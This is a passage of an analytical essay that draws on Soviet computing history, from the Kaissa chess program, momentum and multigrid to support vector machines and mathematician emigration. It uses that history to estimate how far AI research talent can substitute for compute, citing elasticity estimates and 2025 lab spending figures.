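His department had used its computer unusually efficiently, which benefited the physicists. Mathematicians wrote out their solutions on paper and handed them to a separate team of coders, who earned bonuses for error-free programs. In 1963 one of Kronrod's engineers, Nikolai Bessonov, rewrote the machine's instruction system and doubled its power.

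Politics and scarcity are hard to separate here, since the physicists might not have been able to remove Kronrod without the letter. But their complaint is what one would expect when many researchers share one slow machine. Reactor calculations had a known value to the state, while nobody could say what use a chess program had. Time spent testing search methods on the M-20 was experiment compute, and every hour of it delayed somebody else's work. An institute with machine time to spare would have had less reason to object.

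### Kaissa

In 1971 Arlazarov, Anatoly Uskov and Mikhail Donskoy, a recent graduate, began rewriting the program at their new institute. They named it Kaissa, after the goddess of chess. Kaissa ran on a British ICL 4-70 computer, which cost about £600,000 in 1968 and averaged 300,000 operations a second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *ICL 4-70*. That was about 15 times the speed of the M-20.

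The team also made the search faster. ChessBase's *Computer chess pioneer Mikhail Donskoy passes on* (2009) reprints a description of Kaissa's methods by the computer chess historians David Levy and Monroe Newborn. For each depth, Kaissa kept a list of the ten moves that had most often turned out best in other positions, and tried those first. Alpha-beta works better when good moves come early, and this ordering cut the time for a search of five half-moves to a tenth. Kaissa also started each search with a guess at the position's value, which let it discard more lines. It detected the opponent's threats by searching as if it had skipped a turn.

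In August 1974 Kaissa won all four of its games at the first World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm. Its strongest rival, Northwestern University's Chess 4.0, ran on a CDC 6600. Yang rates that machine at 3 million operations a second, about ten times the speed of Kaissa's ICL machine. The British program Master ran on an IBM 360/195, which was more than three times as fast as the CDC 6600, and scored two points out of four. Kaissa was also lucky. It had a lost position for much of its last game, and it never met Chess 4.0 in the tournament because the American program had lost to another opponent. The two drew an exhibition game afterwards.

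Tables of the early championships in Schaeffer, in *CHESS*, make it possible to follow what happened next.

| Year | Kaissa's computer | Kaissa's score | Winner | Winner's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | ICL 4-70 | 4 out of 4, first | Kaissa | ICL 4-70 |
| 1977 | IBM 370/168 | 3 out of 4, joint second | Chess 4.6 | CDC Cyber 176 |
| 1980 | IBM 370/168 | 2 out of 4, joint sixth | Belle | small computer with custom chess circuits |

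At every championship it entered, then, the best Soviet chess program ran on a Western computer.

In 1977 Kaissa lost to Duchess, a Duke University program that ran on an IBM 370/165, a machine from the same family as Kaissa's. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) attributed the loss to a bug that the Soviet team had introduced by reprogramming Kaissa a few weeks before the tournament. Spectators thought the bug had made Kaissa give away a rook for nothing, but giving up the rook was the best way to prolong a game that was already going badly. When the programmers later entered the move everyone had expected, Kaissa found that Duchess could then have sacrificed its queen and forced mate. Chess 4.6 also beat Kaissa in an exhibition game after the tournament. Chess 4.6 had the faster computer, but Marsland attributes its win to far more development and testing since 1974.

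Hardware does not explain much of the decline in 1980 either. Kaissa scored 2, the same as a British program on a minicomputer. The two programs on Cyber 176 computers, Chess 4.9 and Nuchess, scored 2½ and 2. Chaos, a selective program on an ordinary mainframe, tied with Belle for first place and lost only in the playoff. Each program played only four games, so a half-point difference means very little.

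Michael Brudno gives a more convincing explanation. After the 1974 victory, the Soviet government decided that Arlazarov's group had more useful things to do, and the group went to work on databases. Donskoy became the chief system programmer of a database system that more than 2,000 large Soviet plants used in the 1980s. Kaissa received only minor changes, while the Americans kept improving their programs, partly with funding that the Soviet victory had helped them get. The Soviet Union was short of good programmers as well as powerful computers.

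Hardware mattered much more after 1980. Belle's circuits generated and scored positions directly, and by 1983 it examined 110,000 positions a second, while Nuchess examined 3,000 on a Cray-1. The 1983 champion used a Cray X-MP supercomputer, and the 1989 champion, Deep Thought, used specially designed chips. Soviet factories made nothing comparable. Kaissa did not enter the 1983 championship, so nobody knows how well a full-time Soviet team with clever pruning could have kept up.

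Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and chess champion, spent years on a program meant to replace brute calculation with an understanding of the game. It looked for weaknesses in the opponent's position and planned attacks on them. It found the winning combination from his famous 1938 game against Capablanca, which Fritz II, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, missed. But it also overlooked checkmates in two moves, and when his colleagues fixed that, it failed to capture undefended pieces. It never played consistently well. A German journalist, Frederic Friedel, once spent an afternoon in Moscow hearing Botvinnik's team explain "attacking potential", and the evening hearing Arlazarov and Donskoy explain how they saved a few processor cycles on each position. The second kind of talent, which made large calculations faster, was more successful in computer chess, but nobody in either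 country found a way to do without those calculations.

### Physics before the computers arrived

Soviet physicists had urgent problems to solve before they had computers. Ioffe (2012), in *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory*, lists the theory of nuclear reactors among the laboratory's main work between 1945 and 1958, along with a hydrogen bomb design that the Soviets called the "Tube" and the Americans the "Classical Super". Neither country made this design work. American scientists used the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, for hydrogen bomb calculations. Kronrod became head of ITEP's mathematical department in 1949 but got access to an electronic computer only in 1955. In those six years he worked on numerical solutions to physics problems with the theorists Lev Landau and Isaak Pomeranchuk, and received a Stalin Prize for his work at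 the institute.

One of Kronrod's methods shows how much arithmetic good mathematics could save. As a student in the 1940s, he worked in the computing department of the Kurchatov institute, the centre of the Soviet atomic project. There he devised a way to solve equations that describe, for example, how heat or neutrons spread along a line. To calculate such a process, a mathematician divides the line into points and writes one equation for each. A general method needs about 2n³/3 arithmetic operations for n points, or roughly 670,000 for 100 points. But each equation involves only a point and its two neighbours, so Kronrod's method can eliminate the unknowns in one pass along the line and recover them in a second pass back. This takes about 8n operations, or 800 for 100 points.

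At half a minute per operation on a desk calculator, 800 operations take about a day, and 670,000 take nearly three working years. In this case, mathematics made an impractical calculation feasible. But it gave the Soviet Union no lasting advantage, because Western mathematicians found the same method at about the same time. The saving also depends on the shape of the problem, because on a surface or in a volume each point has more neighbours and a single pass no longer solves the equations.

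Kronrod's group used a similar approach on chess problems. In the "untouchable king" problem, White has to give mate without moving its own king. The group started from the positions in which Black is already checkmated, marked every position from which White could reach one of them in a single move, and continued backwards. This avoided following the enormous number of lines that lead forward from the starting position. Only two pieces can move, so they have at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 arrangements on the board. Michael Brudno writes that it was the first chess problem a computer solved before a person did.

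### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a harder test than chess or bomb calculations of whether good theorists can manage without good machines, because a forecast must be finished before the weather arrives. A chess move sent by telegraph could wait a week, and a bomb calculation could wait months. Yang compares how five countries began to forecast with computers, but the Soviet Union is not one of them.

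In weather forecasting, too, the mathematics came before the computing. In 1950 an American group that included Jule Charney and John von Neumann used the ENIAC to make the first computer forecast. To make the calculation small enough, they used a simplified model that assumes air density depends only on pressure. Even so, a 24-hour forecast took 24 hours to compute.

| Country | First computer dedicated to forecasting | First regular computer forecasts |
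|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |

No country produced regular forecasts before it had a computer for the purpose, and four of the five started in the year they got one. Five cases are few, and a government that takes forecasting seriously is likely to buy the computer and start the forecasts together. Britain, the exception, started six years after getting its computer, which shows that a machine was not enough. The head of the British research programme preferred a more realistic model, which needed more calculation, when his staff had to borrow a university computer at weekends. He was also unenthusiastic about replacing human forecasters. Regular forecasts started only in 1965, when a new director announced them against his staff's advice, a month after taking over.

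Sweden did well with few resources. In 1948 the United States signalled that it would restrict computer exports, so the Swedish government built its own machine, modelled on von Neumann's design. It was briefly the fastest in the world. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist who had returned from America, recruited foreign colleagues and persuaded the air force to pay for weather forecasts. A small country could do this in 1953 because a small team could still build a leading computer, as Lebedev's group did in Moscow at about the same time.

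Japan is the closest parallel to the Soviet case. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University began publishing on computer forecasting in 1950, the year of the ENIAC experiment, and was the first to apply such models to the paths of typhoons. The group had little money, and its computer used electromechanical relays, which were far slower than vacuum tubes. Japan could not produce regular forecasts until the weather agency installed an IBM 704 in 1959. Yang rates that computer at 12,000 operations a second, roughly comparable to the M-20. So Japan's theorists needed only a modest amount of compute for regular forecasts, but they lacked it for nine years. Almost a dozen of Syono's students left for American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s.

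## Who put Soviet theory to use?

Unlike Syono's students, Soviet mathematicians could rarely leave the country before the late 1980s, but foreigners could read much of their work. Borjas and Doran note that from 1949 the National Science Foundation, scientific societies and private companies in North America translated Soviet journals into English. If a theory is useful only with fast computers or a strong industry, publishing it mostly helps whichever country has them. Four Soviet ideas that ended up in Western technology support this argument to different degrees.

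### Momentum

Gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting a neural network's parameters, calculates the direction in which the network's error falls most steeply, takes a small step that way, and repeats. It works badly when the error is shaped like a long, narrow valley, because it zigzags between the steep sides while making little progress along the floor.

In 1964 Boris Polyak, a Moscow mathematician, proposed adding to each step of gradient descent a fixed fraction of the previous step, a technique now called momentum. A University of Toronto lecture compares this to a heavy ball rolling over a nearly flat surface. In a narrow valley, successive slopes across the valley point in opposite directions and cancel out, while those along the floor agree, so the steps get longer. With a fraction of 0.9, they grow to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times their original length. If the valley curves 10,000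 times more sharply across than along, momentum cuts the number of steps by a factor of about √10,000, or 100. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov modified the method slightly by calculating the slope at the point the momentum was about to reach. He proved that for any smooth, bowl-shaped function the remaining error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t², compared with the usual guarantee of 1/t for gradient descent.

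Momentum also works on neural networks, although these guarantees do not cover them because their error functions are not bowl-shaped. Early in the 2010s, researchers training deep networks found that gradient descent could nearly match a much more elaborate method if they chose the starting parameters well and increased the momentum on a careful schedule. They had graphics chips and large data sets. Polyak lacked both in 1964, but so did everyone else, so his theory was decades early and no rival beat the Soviet Union to this use. Momentum was easy to adopt, since the program only has to store one extra number for each parameter, and the people who gained most were those with the largest networks to train.

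### Multigrid

Kronrod's single pass solved equations for points along a line, but engineers also need temperatures, pressures or electric fields across a surface. They cover the surface with a grid and write an equation linking each point to its neighbours. A common way to solve these equations is relaxation, which starts with a guess and sweeps over the grid, resetting each value to fit its neighbours. A few sweeps remove errors that change sharply from one point to the next but hardly affect errors that vary smoothly across the whole grid.

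In 1962 Radii Fedorenko, another Moscow mathematician, combined relaxation with a second, coarser grid. An error that is smooth on the fine grid looks jagged on the coarse one, so a few sweeps there remove it with little computation. The program then carries the correction back to the fine grid. In 1964 Fedorenko extended the method to a series of grids and proved how fast it converges, and in 1966 Nikolai Bakhvalov developed it further. Each grid has a quarter as many points as the one before, so the coarser grids together add only about a third to the work (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …).

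For a standard test problem on a grid of 100 × 100 points, the simplest kind of relaxation needs about 4,700 sweeps to reduce the error tenfold, while multigrid needs the equivalent of perhaps ten. At five operations per point per sweep, that is 235 million operations compared with 500,000. But a better kind of relaxation, which mathematicians had known since about 1950, needs only about 37 sweeps. Multigrid's advantage over that method is less than fourfold on this grid and nearly 40-fold on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 points.

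This probably explains part of the delay. The M-20's memory could not hold even the small grid, and on grids that did fit, multigrid was hardly worth the extra programming. Achi Brandt, an Israeli mathematician, turned the method into efficient working programs in the 1970s, and Wolfgang Hackbusch developed it in West Germany. By then computers could hold grids large enough for multigrid to be clearly faster. But slow machines don't explain the whole delay, because some Soviet institutes had a BESM-6 by the late 1960s, and their programmers could have done much of the same work.

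### Stealth aircraft

A radar wave creates electric currents in an aircraft's metal skin, which send some of the wave back. Physical optics, an older way to calculate this echo, treats every patch of skin as part of an endless flat sheet, so it is inaccurate near edges, where the currents are different. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, worked out the extra currents and checked the resulting echoes against exact theory and experiments. The correction is small for an ordinary aircraft but matters a great deal for one whose surfaces deflect the main reflection away from the radar, because edges then produce much of the remaining echo.

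The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* credits the theory with a central role in the design methods of Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret development shop. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist there, turned it into a computer program within months, according to a personal web page, *Pytor Ufimtsev*. The program could handle only flat panels, which is why the F-117 stealth fighter has a faceted body. Northrop used the theory for the B-2 bomber.

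The same web page describes Ufimtsev's work as almost ignored in the Soviet Union. This is weak evidence, because secret military work might have left no public trace. But Soviet authors needed a permit certifying that a publication revealed no secrets, so the censors evidently saw little military value in the book. Lockheed had better computers than Ufimtsev, designers looking for a shape that radar could not detect, and a government willing to pay for an aircraft that flew badly. The Soviet Union also had capable aircraft designers and some computers, so the lack of a government customer may have mattered more than the shortage of computing power.

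### Support vector machines

In 1962 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together at the Moscow institute that later housed the Kaissa team. They wanted to know when a rule that sorts its training examples correctly will also sort new ones correctly. Suppose a program chooses among N rules. If a rule is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases, its chance of sorting l random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^l. The chance that at least one such rule sorts them all correctly is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^l, and (ln N − ln δ)/ε examples are enough to keep it below δ. For a million rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, about 370 examples are enough.

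The number of rules, N, matters because the program picks a rule based on how well it did, and with more rules to choose from, one is more likely to have done well by luck. Colleagues objected that N should not matter, because the formula for a single rule holds for each of them. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) describes years of such arguments.

In 1966 the two men extended the result to infinite sets of rules. They replaced N with a measure now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points on a plane in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. If the dimension is finite, enough examples will reliably distinguish good rules from bad ones. Boris Gnedenko, a leading probability theorist, told them this was not statistics. The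 journal of the Academy of Sciences published their short announcement under cybernetics in 1968, two years after they first submitted it.

They also had an algorithm that sorted examples into two groups by finding a boundary between them. In a later version, the boundary lay as far as possible from both groups. Until 1964 the institute had only analogue computers, and entering data into them was difficult. The easiest way was to calculate the scalar product of each pair of examples by hand (multiply matching coordinates and add the results), then set the machine's resistors accordingly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore rewrote the method to need only scalar products. Once digital computers arrived, that version seemed to have little use.

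Mark Aizerman's laboratory, in the same institute, had published the idea that Vapnik's method lacked, the kernel, in 1964. A kernel is a formula that gives the scalar product of two examples in a much larger space without constructing that space. For example, raising the ordinary scalar product of two 256-pixel images to the seventh power has the same effect as comparing about 10¹⁶ combinations of pixels. With kernels, Vapnik's method could draw curved boundaries with little more computation than straight ones. But the institute's director had set the two laboratories up as rivals, and nobody combined the two ideas for more than 25 years.

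Researchers at Bell Labs in New Jersey put Soviet theory to use in 1991, a year after Vapnik moved there. Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* (2016) that she shared an office with him and knew Aizerman's method from her doctoral work in Paris. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley, and she suggested adding the kernel. Vapnik resisted at first because the idea came from Aizerman's competing team.

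Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to groups that no boundary separates perfectly. They trained it on 7,300 handwritten digits from American mail, and its error rate on new digits was about 4.2%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network designed for the task and 2.5% for people. With 60,000 training digits from another collection, the error rate was 1.1%. Bell Labs had digitised data, fast computers and researchers who tested competing methods on the same examples. The postal digits alone contained 1.9 million pixel values.

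Combining the two ideas did not require the machines, although they made the tests possible. Vapnik's theory was also known abroad before he arrived, although ETHW's *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, a biography on an engineering-history site, describes it as unknown. The American mathematician Richard Dudley reviewed the main papers in 1969 and 1972, and American computer scientists were using the VC dimension by 1986. Westerners had read the theory for two decades, but the invention came only after Vapnik was sharing an office with someone who knew the rival method.

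### Soviet uses of Soviet theory

The first practical uses of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work were in the Soviet Union. According to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, the institute applied their methods to medical diagnosis with the national cancer centre, and to mapping ore with a geological institute. Chervonenkis built a system that traced the outlines of ore bodies automatically. It began running in 1986 at the world's largest gold deposit, Muruntau in Uzbekistan, and won him a State Prize the next year. Better decisions were very valuable in both uses, and neither use needed a mass-produced computer.

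Nuclear fusion is a clearer case of the Soviet Union being the first to use its own theory. In the early 1950s Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov proposed confining hot gas with magnetic fields in a ring-shaped chamber, the tokamak. Soviet engineers built the machines, and in 1968 they reported temperatures well above those of Western designs. A British team confirmed the result the following year, and American laboratories then switched to tokamaks. The work required only a few machines, which one well-supported institute could build. Soviet chess programmers also used alpha-beta pruning effectively as early as anyone.

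The four ideas are also famous because Western companies and researchers put them to use. The history of a theory that Soviet engineers used first, especially in secret, is less likely to be well known, so these cases probably exaggerate how often the Soviet Union failed to use its own ideas.

### Emigration after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians as well as papers could cross the border. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields for decades, and almost nobody had expected the barrier to fall. These conditions allowed Borjas and Doran to compare Americans who worked in the fields the Soviets favoured with Americans who did not, before and after 1992. They used the American Mathematical Society's records of published papers and separate databases of citations and doctorates.

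They counted 1,051 emigrants, or 8.6% of the Soviet mathematicians in their data.

| | Moved to the United States | Moved elsewhere | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mathematicians | 336 | 715 | 11,173 |
| Average papers, 1978–91 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| Average citations to those papers | 74.6 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Median number of fields | 5.5 | 5 | 2 |

Multiplying these averages by the numbers of people shows that the emigrants had written about 15% of the group's papers before 1992 and received about a third of the citations. The citation share is probably somewhat too high, because the database counts only citations made since 2000, when the emigrants had Western colleagues to cite them. Even so, the former Soviet republics lost far more than a twelfth of their best mathematics when one mathematician in twelve emigrated.

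Personal contact also made old ideas easier to use. After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse, which Americans could have read all along, rose about 40% above their earlier trend. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, asked American colleagues about one problem for 20 years before a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, could help him. In 1962 NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959, even though English translations of the Soviet results had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

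The Americans who had worked on similar problems did worse after the Soviets arrived. Borjas and Doran estimate that someone whose fields matched the Soviet pattern exactly would publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than someone whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 fewer papers, compared with the 6.8 that the average American published. Few came close to an exact match, so the typical loss was smaller. American universities had a limited number of jobs, and in 1991 unemployment among new mathematics doctorates reached 12%. Borjas and Doran found no substantial increase in the total output of mathematicians at American institutions.

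This last finding depends on an estimate of what Americans would have published without the newcomers, and a count of papers may miss the value of a new idea. But the finding suggests that talent has limited effect without other resources, even in a subject that needs hardly any equipment. The scarce resources in mathematics were jobs and journal space, and a country that attracts AI researchers also has to give them compute.

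The study covers only mathematicians and only up to 2008. A comparable count of AI researchers would have to separate people trained in the Soviet Union from those who left as children. Vapnik was 53 when he moved to Bell Labs, and he later became a professor at Columbia University. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was born in the Russian city of Gorky but left at five and trained in Canada. Soviet schools and seminars contributed something to Vapnik's work but very little to Sutskever's.

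### Keeping people and ideas

The Soviet Union had many talented mathematicians, but to gain a lead from them, the state also had to keep both them and their ideas at home, or use the ideas before anyone else did. It kept nearly all the mathematicians until the late 1980s. Polyak, whom Borjas and Doran quote, remembered officials opening every letter to and from abroad, and the secret police investigating a colleague because an American had written to him about a paper. Fedorenko's and Ufimtsev's theories still reached foreign readers, but these controls stopped Soviet mathematicians from having the conversations that made such theories useful.

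Stricter secrecy might have kept the stealth theory from foreigners, but it would have done little for Soviet computing, because the Soviet Union could still use an idea after foreigners had read it. It lost only its head start, which matters more to a country trying to catch up with the leader in AI.

A country can still benefit from researchers who also work abroad. Chervonenkis worked at the Moscow institute for the rest of his life and became a professor at the University of London in 2000. From 2007 he also lectured at the data-analysis school of the Russian search company Yandex, and one of his last projects there was deciding where to place advertisements among search results.

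## How do talent and compute combine in AI research?

Kronrod's method for solving equations along a line saved so much arithmetic that, for that problem, one good mathematician helped as much as a much faster machine would have. Syono's group in Tokyo also had good mathematics, but it could not produce regular weather forecasts until Japan bought a computer. Economists use one number, the elasticity of substitution, to describe where an activity lies between these cases. Two inputs are called substitutes when it is above 1, because they replace each other well, and complements when it is near 0, because each is useless without the other.

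### The production function

A common formula for combining two inputs is R = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where R is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research talent, and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If r is ½, the elasticity is 2, and if r is −1, it is ½. As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula approaches K^a × L^(1 − a).

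Suppose the leader's compute, talent and output all equal 1, a is 0.5, and a rival state has a tenth of the leader's compute. At an elasticity of 2, the state's output is (0.5√0.1 + 0.5√L)². This equals 1 when √L is 2 − √0.1, or about 1.68, so the state needs about 2.8 times the leader's talent to match the leader's output. At an elasticity of 1, output is √(0.1 × L), and the state needs 10 times the talent. At an elasticity of ½, output is 1/(5 + 0.5/L), which stays below 20% of the leader's output however large L becomes.

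The table repeats the calculation for 1%, a plausible figure for Soviet scientific computing once American machines other than Crays count too.

| Elasticity | Output at 10% of the compute, same talent | Talent needed to match the leader | Output at 1% of the compute, same talent | Talent needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times | 30% | 3.6 times |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times | 10% | 100 times |
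| ½ | 18% | impossible (ceiling of 20%) | 2% | impossible (ceiling of 2%) |

At an elasticity of ½, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal talent is already close to the most its compute allows, so training more mathematicians would gain it almost nothing. At an elasticity of 2, the formula implies that a state with four times the leader's talent could match the leader with no computers at all. That is hardly believable, because AI researchers find out what works by running it. An elasticity that fits companies with plenty of chips may therefore be badly wrong for a state with almost none.

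### Matching the leader's research is not enough

The formula covers only the invention of better methods. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good methods would still have only a tenth of the leader's effective compute. To catch up, it would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's.

The research needed to offset a shortage of compute with more efficient methods depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. That is a return of about 1, so methods ten times as efficient require about ten times the research. To do that much research with a tenth of the leader's compute, a state would need 36 times the leader's talent at an elasticity of 2 and 1,000 times at an elasticity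 of 1, compared with 2.8 and 10 times to match the leader's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central estimates of the return between about 0.8 and 4. At a return of 2, the state would need about 10 times the leader's talent at the higher elasticity and 100 times at the lower.

The elasticity has less effect on how far behind a state falls. Suppose again that the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and that the state has a tenth of the compute, the same talent and a return to research of 1. A state that copies every method immediately will be 12 months behind. If it invents all its own methods instead, it will be about 16 months behind at an elasticity of 2 and 21 months behind at ½. Doubling its talent would shorten that lag by about three months at an elasticity of 2, but by only about a week at ½. With 1% of the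 compute, the lag is 24 months for a state that copies immediately and 30 to 44 months for one that invents its own methods. So a talented state with few chips will probably gain more from reading the leader's work than from trying to develop better methods itself.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. Their data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

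Whitfill and Wu assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, the company shifts towards compute, and the size of the shift measures the elasticity of substitution between the two. They estimate this elasticity at 2.58, which means that if salaries doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee would rise about sixfold. By this estimate, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute could match its research with about 2.5 times the talent, if compute and talent have equal weight.

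Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As models grow, testing an idea at realistic scale takes a bigger experiment each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a company's research compute by the compute of its training runs, which gives the number of full-scale experiments it could run. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, a state with a tenth of the leader's experiments does a tenth of its research, however many mathematicians it has.

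The two versions differ on whether the results of small experiments hold at full scale. If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full scale and trust the result, raw compute is the right measure, and clever people can save a lot of it by choosing experiments well. If ideas often fail when scaled up, researchers have to test them on large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements work better with more compute, which favours the second view.

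The data are too weak to settle the matter. The staff figures do not separate researchers from sales or administrative staff, and many of the salaries are estimates from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Much of the reported training spending therefore probably went to experiments that never became a product.

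Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute would do little harm if the true ratio were some other constant, but nobody knows whether it was constant. The assumption also fixes the number of full-scale experiments at the same level in every year, although the experiments version is supposed to measure how companies adjusted that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which is probably the main reason the equation fits 98% of the variation. Once training compute is held constant, the estimated elasticity depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices.

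In Whitfill and Wu's checks, the experiments estimate stays near or below zero, except in one that gives 0.13. The raw-compute estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. Because 0.89 is below 1, it would make compute and talent mild complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, wrote a year later that the findings were inconclusive.

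### An estimate that favours talent

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about talent. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research output is K^a × L^(1 − a), where K is compute and L is labour. They estimate a from payrolls, because in theory a well-run organisation spends a share of its income on each input equal to that input's weight. American research and development organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on staff, which implies a weight of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute.

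With those weights, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute could match its research with only 1.8 times the talent, and a state with 1% of the compute could do so with 3.2 times the talent.

Douglas and Verstyuk test the formula against long-run records. Computing power has doubled about every two years and the number of AI papers and patents about every ten, and a weight of 0.2 explains the difference. But scores on machine-learning benchmarks, which are closer to what matters for frontier AI, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk think the mismatch may be because they underestimated the growth of AI compute. They assumed that AI took a constant share of all American computing, yet Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of national investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

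The choice of organisations matters even more. Payroll accounts for most of the spending at the average American research organisation because most do not need thousands of chips. Companies that develop large models do need them, so the weights on payroll and compute are nearly reversed.

### What laboratories spend on people and machines

Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research output would rise with 1% more of that input. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

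| Company | Period in 2025 | Research and development compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | full year | $4.1 billion | up to $2.9 billion | at least 59% |
| MiniMax | January–September | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai | January–June | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

Anthropic's staff figure includes every cost other than compute, so its true compute share is higher. All three staff figures also include people who do no research. But the compute figures include final training runs, and removing these would lower the Chinese compute shares to about 70%.

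With Anthropic's split as the weight and an elasticity of 1, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 26 times as much talent to match the leader's research. With MiniMax's split, it would need about 900 times as much. Douglas and Verstyuk's weights gave 1.8 times. These answers differ only because they use different payrolls, and for frontier AI the developers' own payrolls are the better guide. But those payrolls measure the effect of having slightly more or less compute than a company has now, so they are a poor guide to what happens when nine-tenths of it is missing.

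Salaries are lower in China, and American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. If researchers could easily replace chips, we would expect these companies to shift their spending towards staff. But MiniMax and Z.ai each spent $2.50 to $3 on research and development compute for every dollar on staff. This counts against a high elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, although a few months of accounts from two companies are weak evidence.

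More recent figures for Anthropic come from its planned public share sale, for which a draft prospectus leaked in September 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, with revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss above $8 billion. Compute therefore accounted for at most 58% of total costs of more than $12.6 billion. By Epoch AI's figures, compute for research and customers together accounted for 57% of costs at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, although Anthropic spent 20 to 30 times as much a year as either.

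Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the formal registration of its shares, on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as committing the company to roughly $800 billion of compute, and he expects the company to need more. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI.

Talent can indirectly make up for a lack of compute by earning revenue. Good researchers make a good model, customers pay for it, and the company buys more chips. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in one quarter. Soviet institutes could not do this, since they had no customers abroad and no right to spend what they earned on foreign machines. Today, a state under export controls could sell AI services and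 still be barred from buying the best chips.

Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments also took most of the compute behind OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, as they did at OpenAI and the two Chinese companies. Companies evidently believe it is worth spending several times as much on trying out ideas as on the final training run. Some research compute now runs AI systems that write code, so the line between staff and compute is becoming less clear.

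### Asking the researchers

*The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered more than 400 AI researchers, who tended to name talent rather than compute as the main limit on their work. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the survey covered AI researchers in general, many of whom worked on projects far smaller than a frontier model, and because spending on compute has grown enormously since.

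Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Better still, a company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they suggest using AI systems in place of extra staff.

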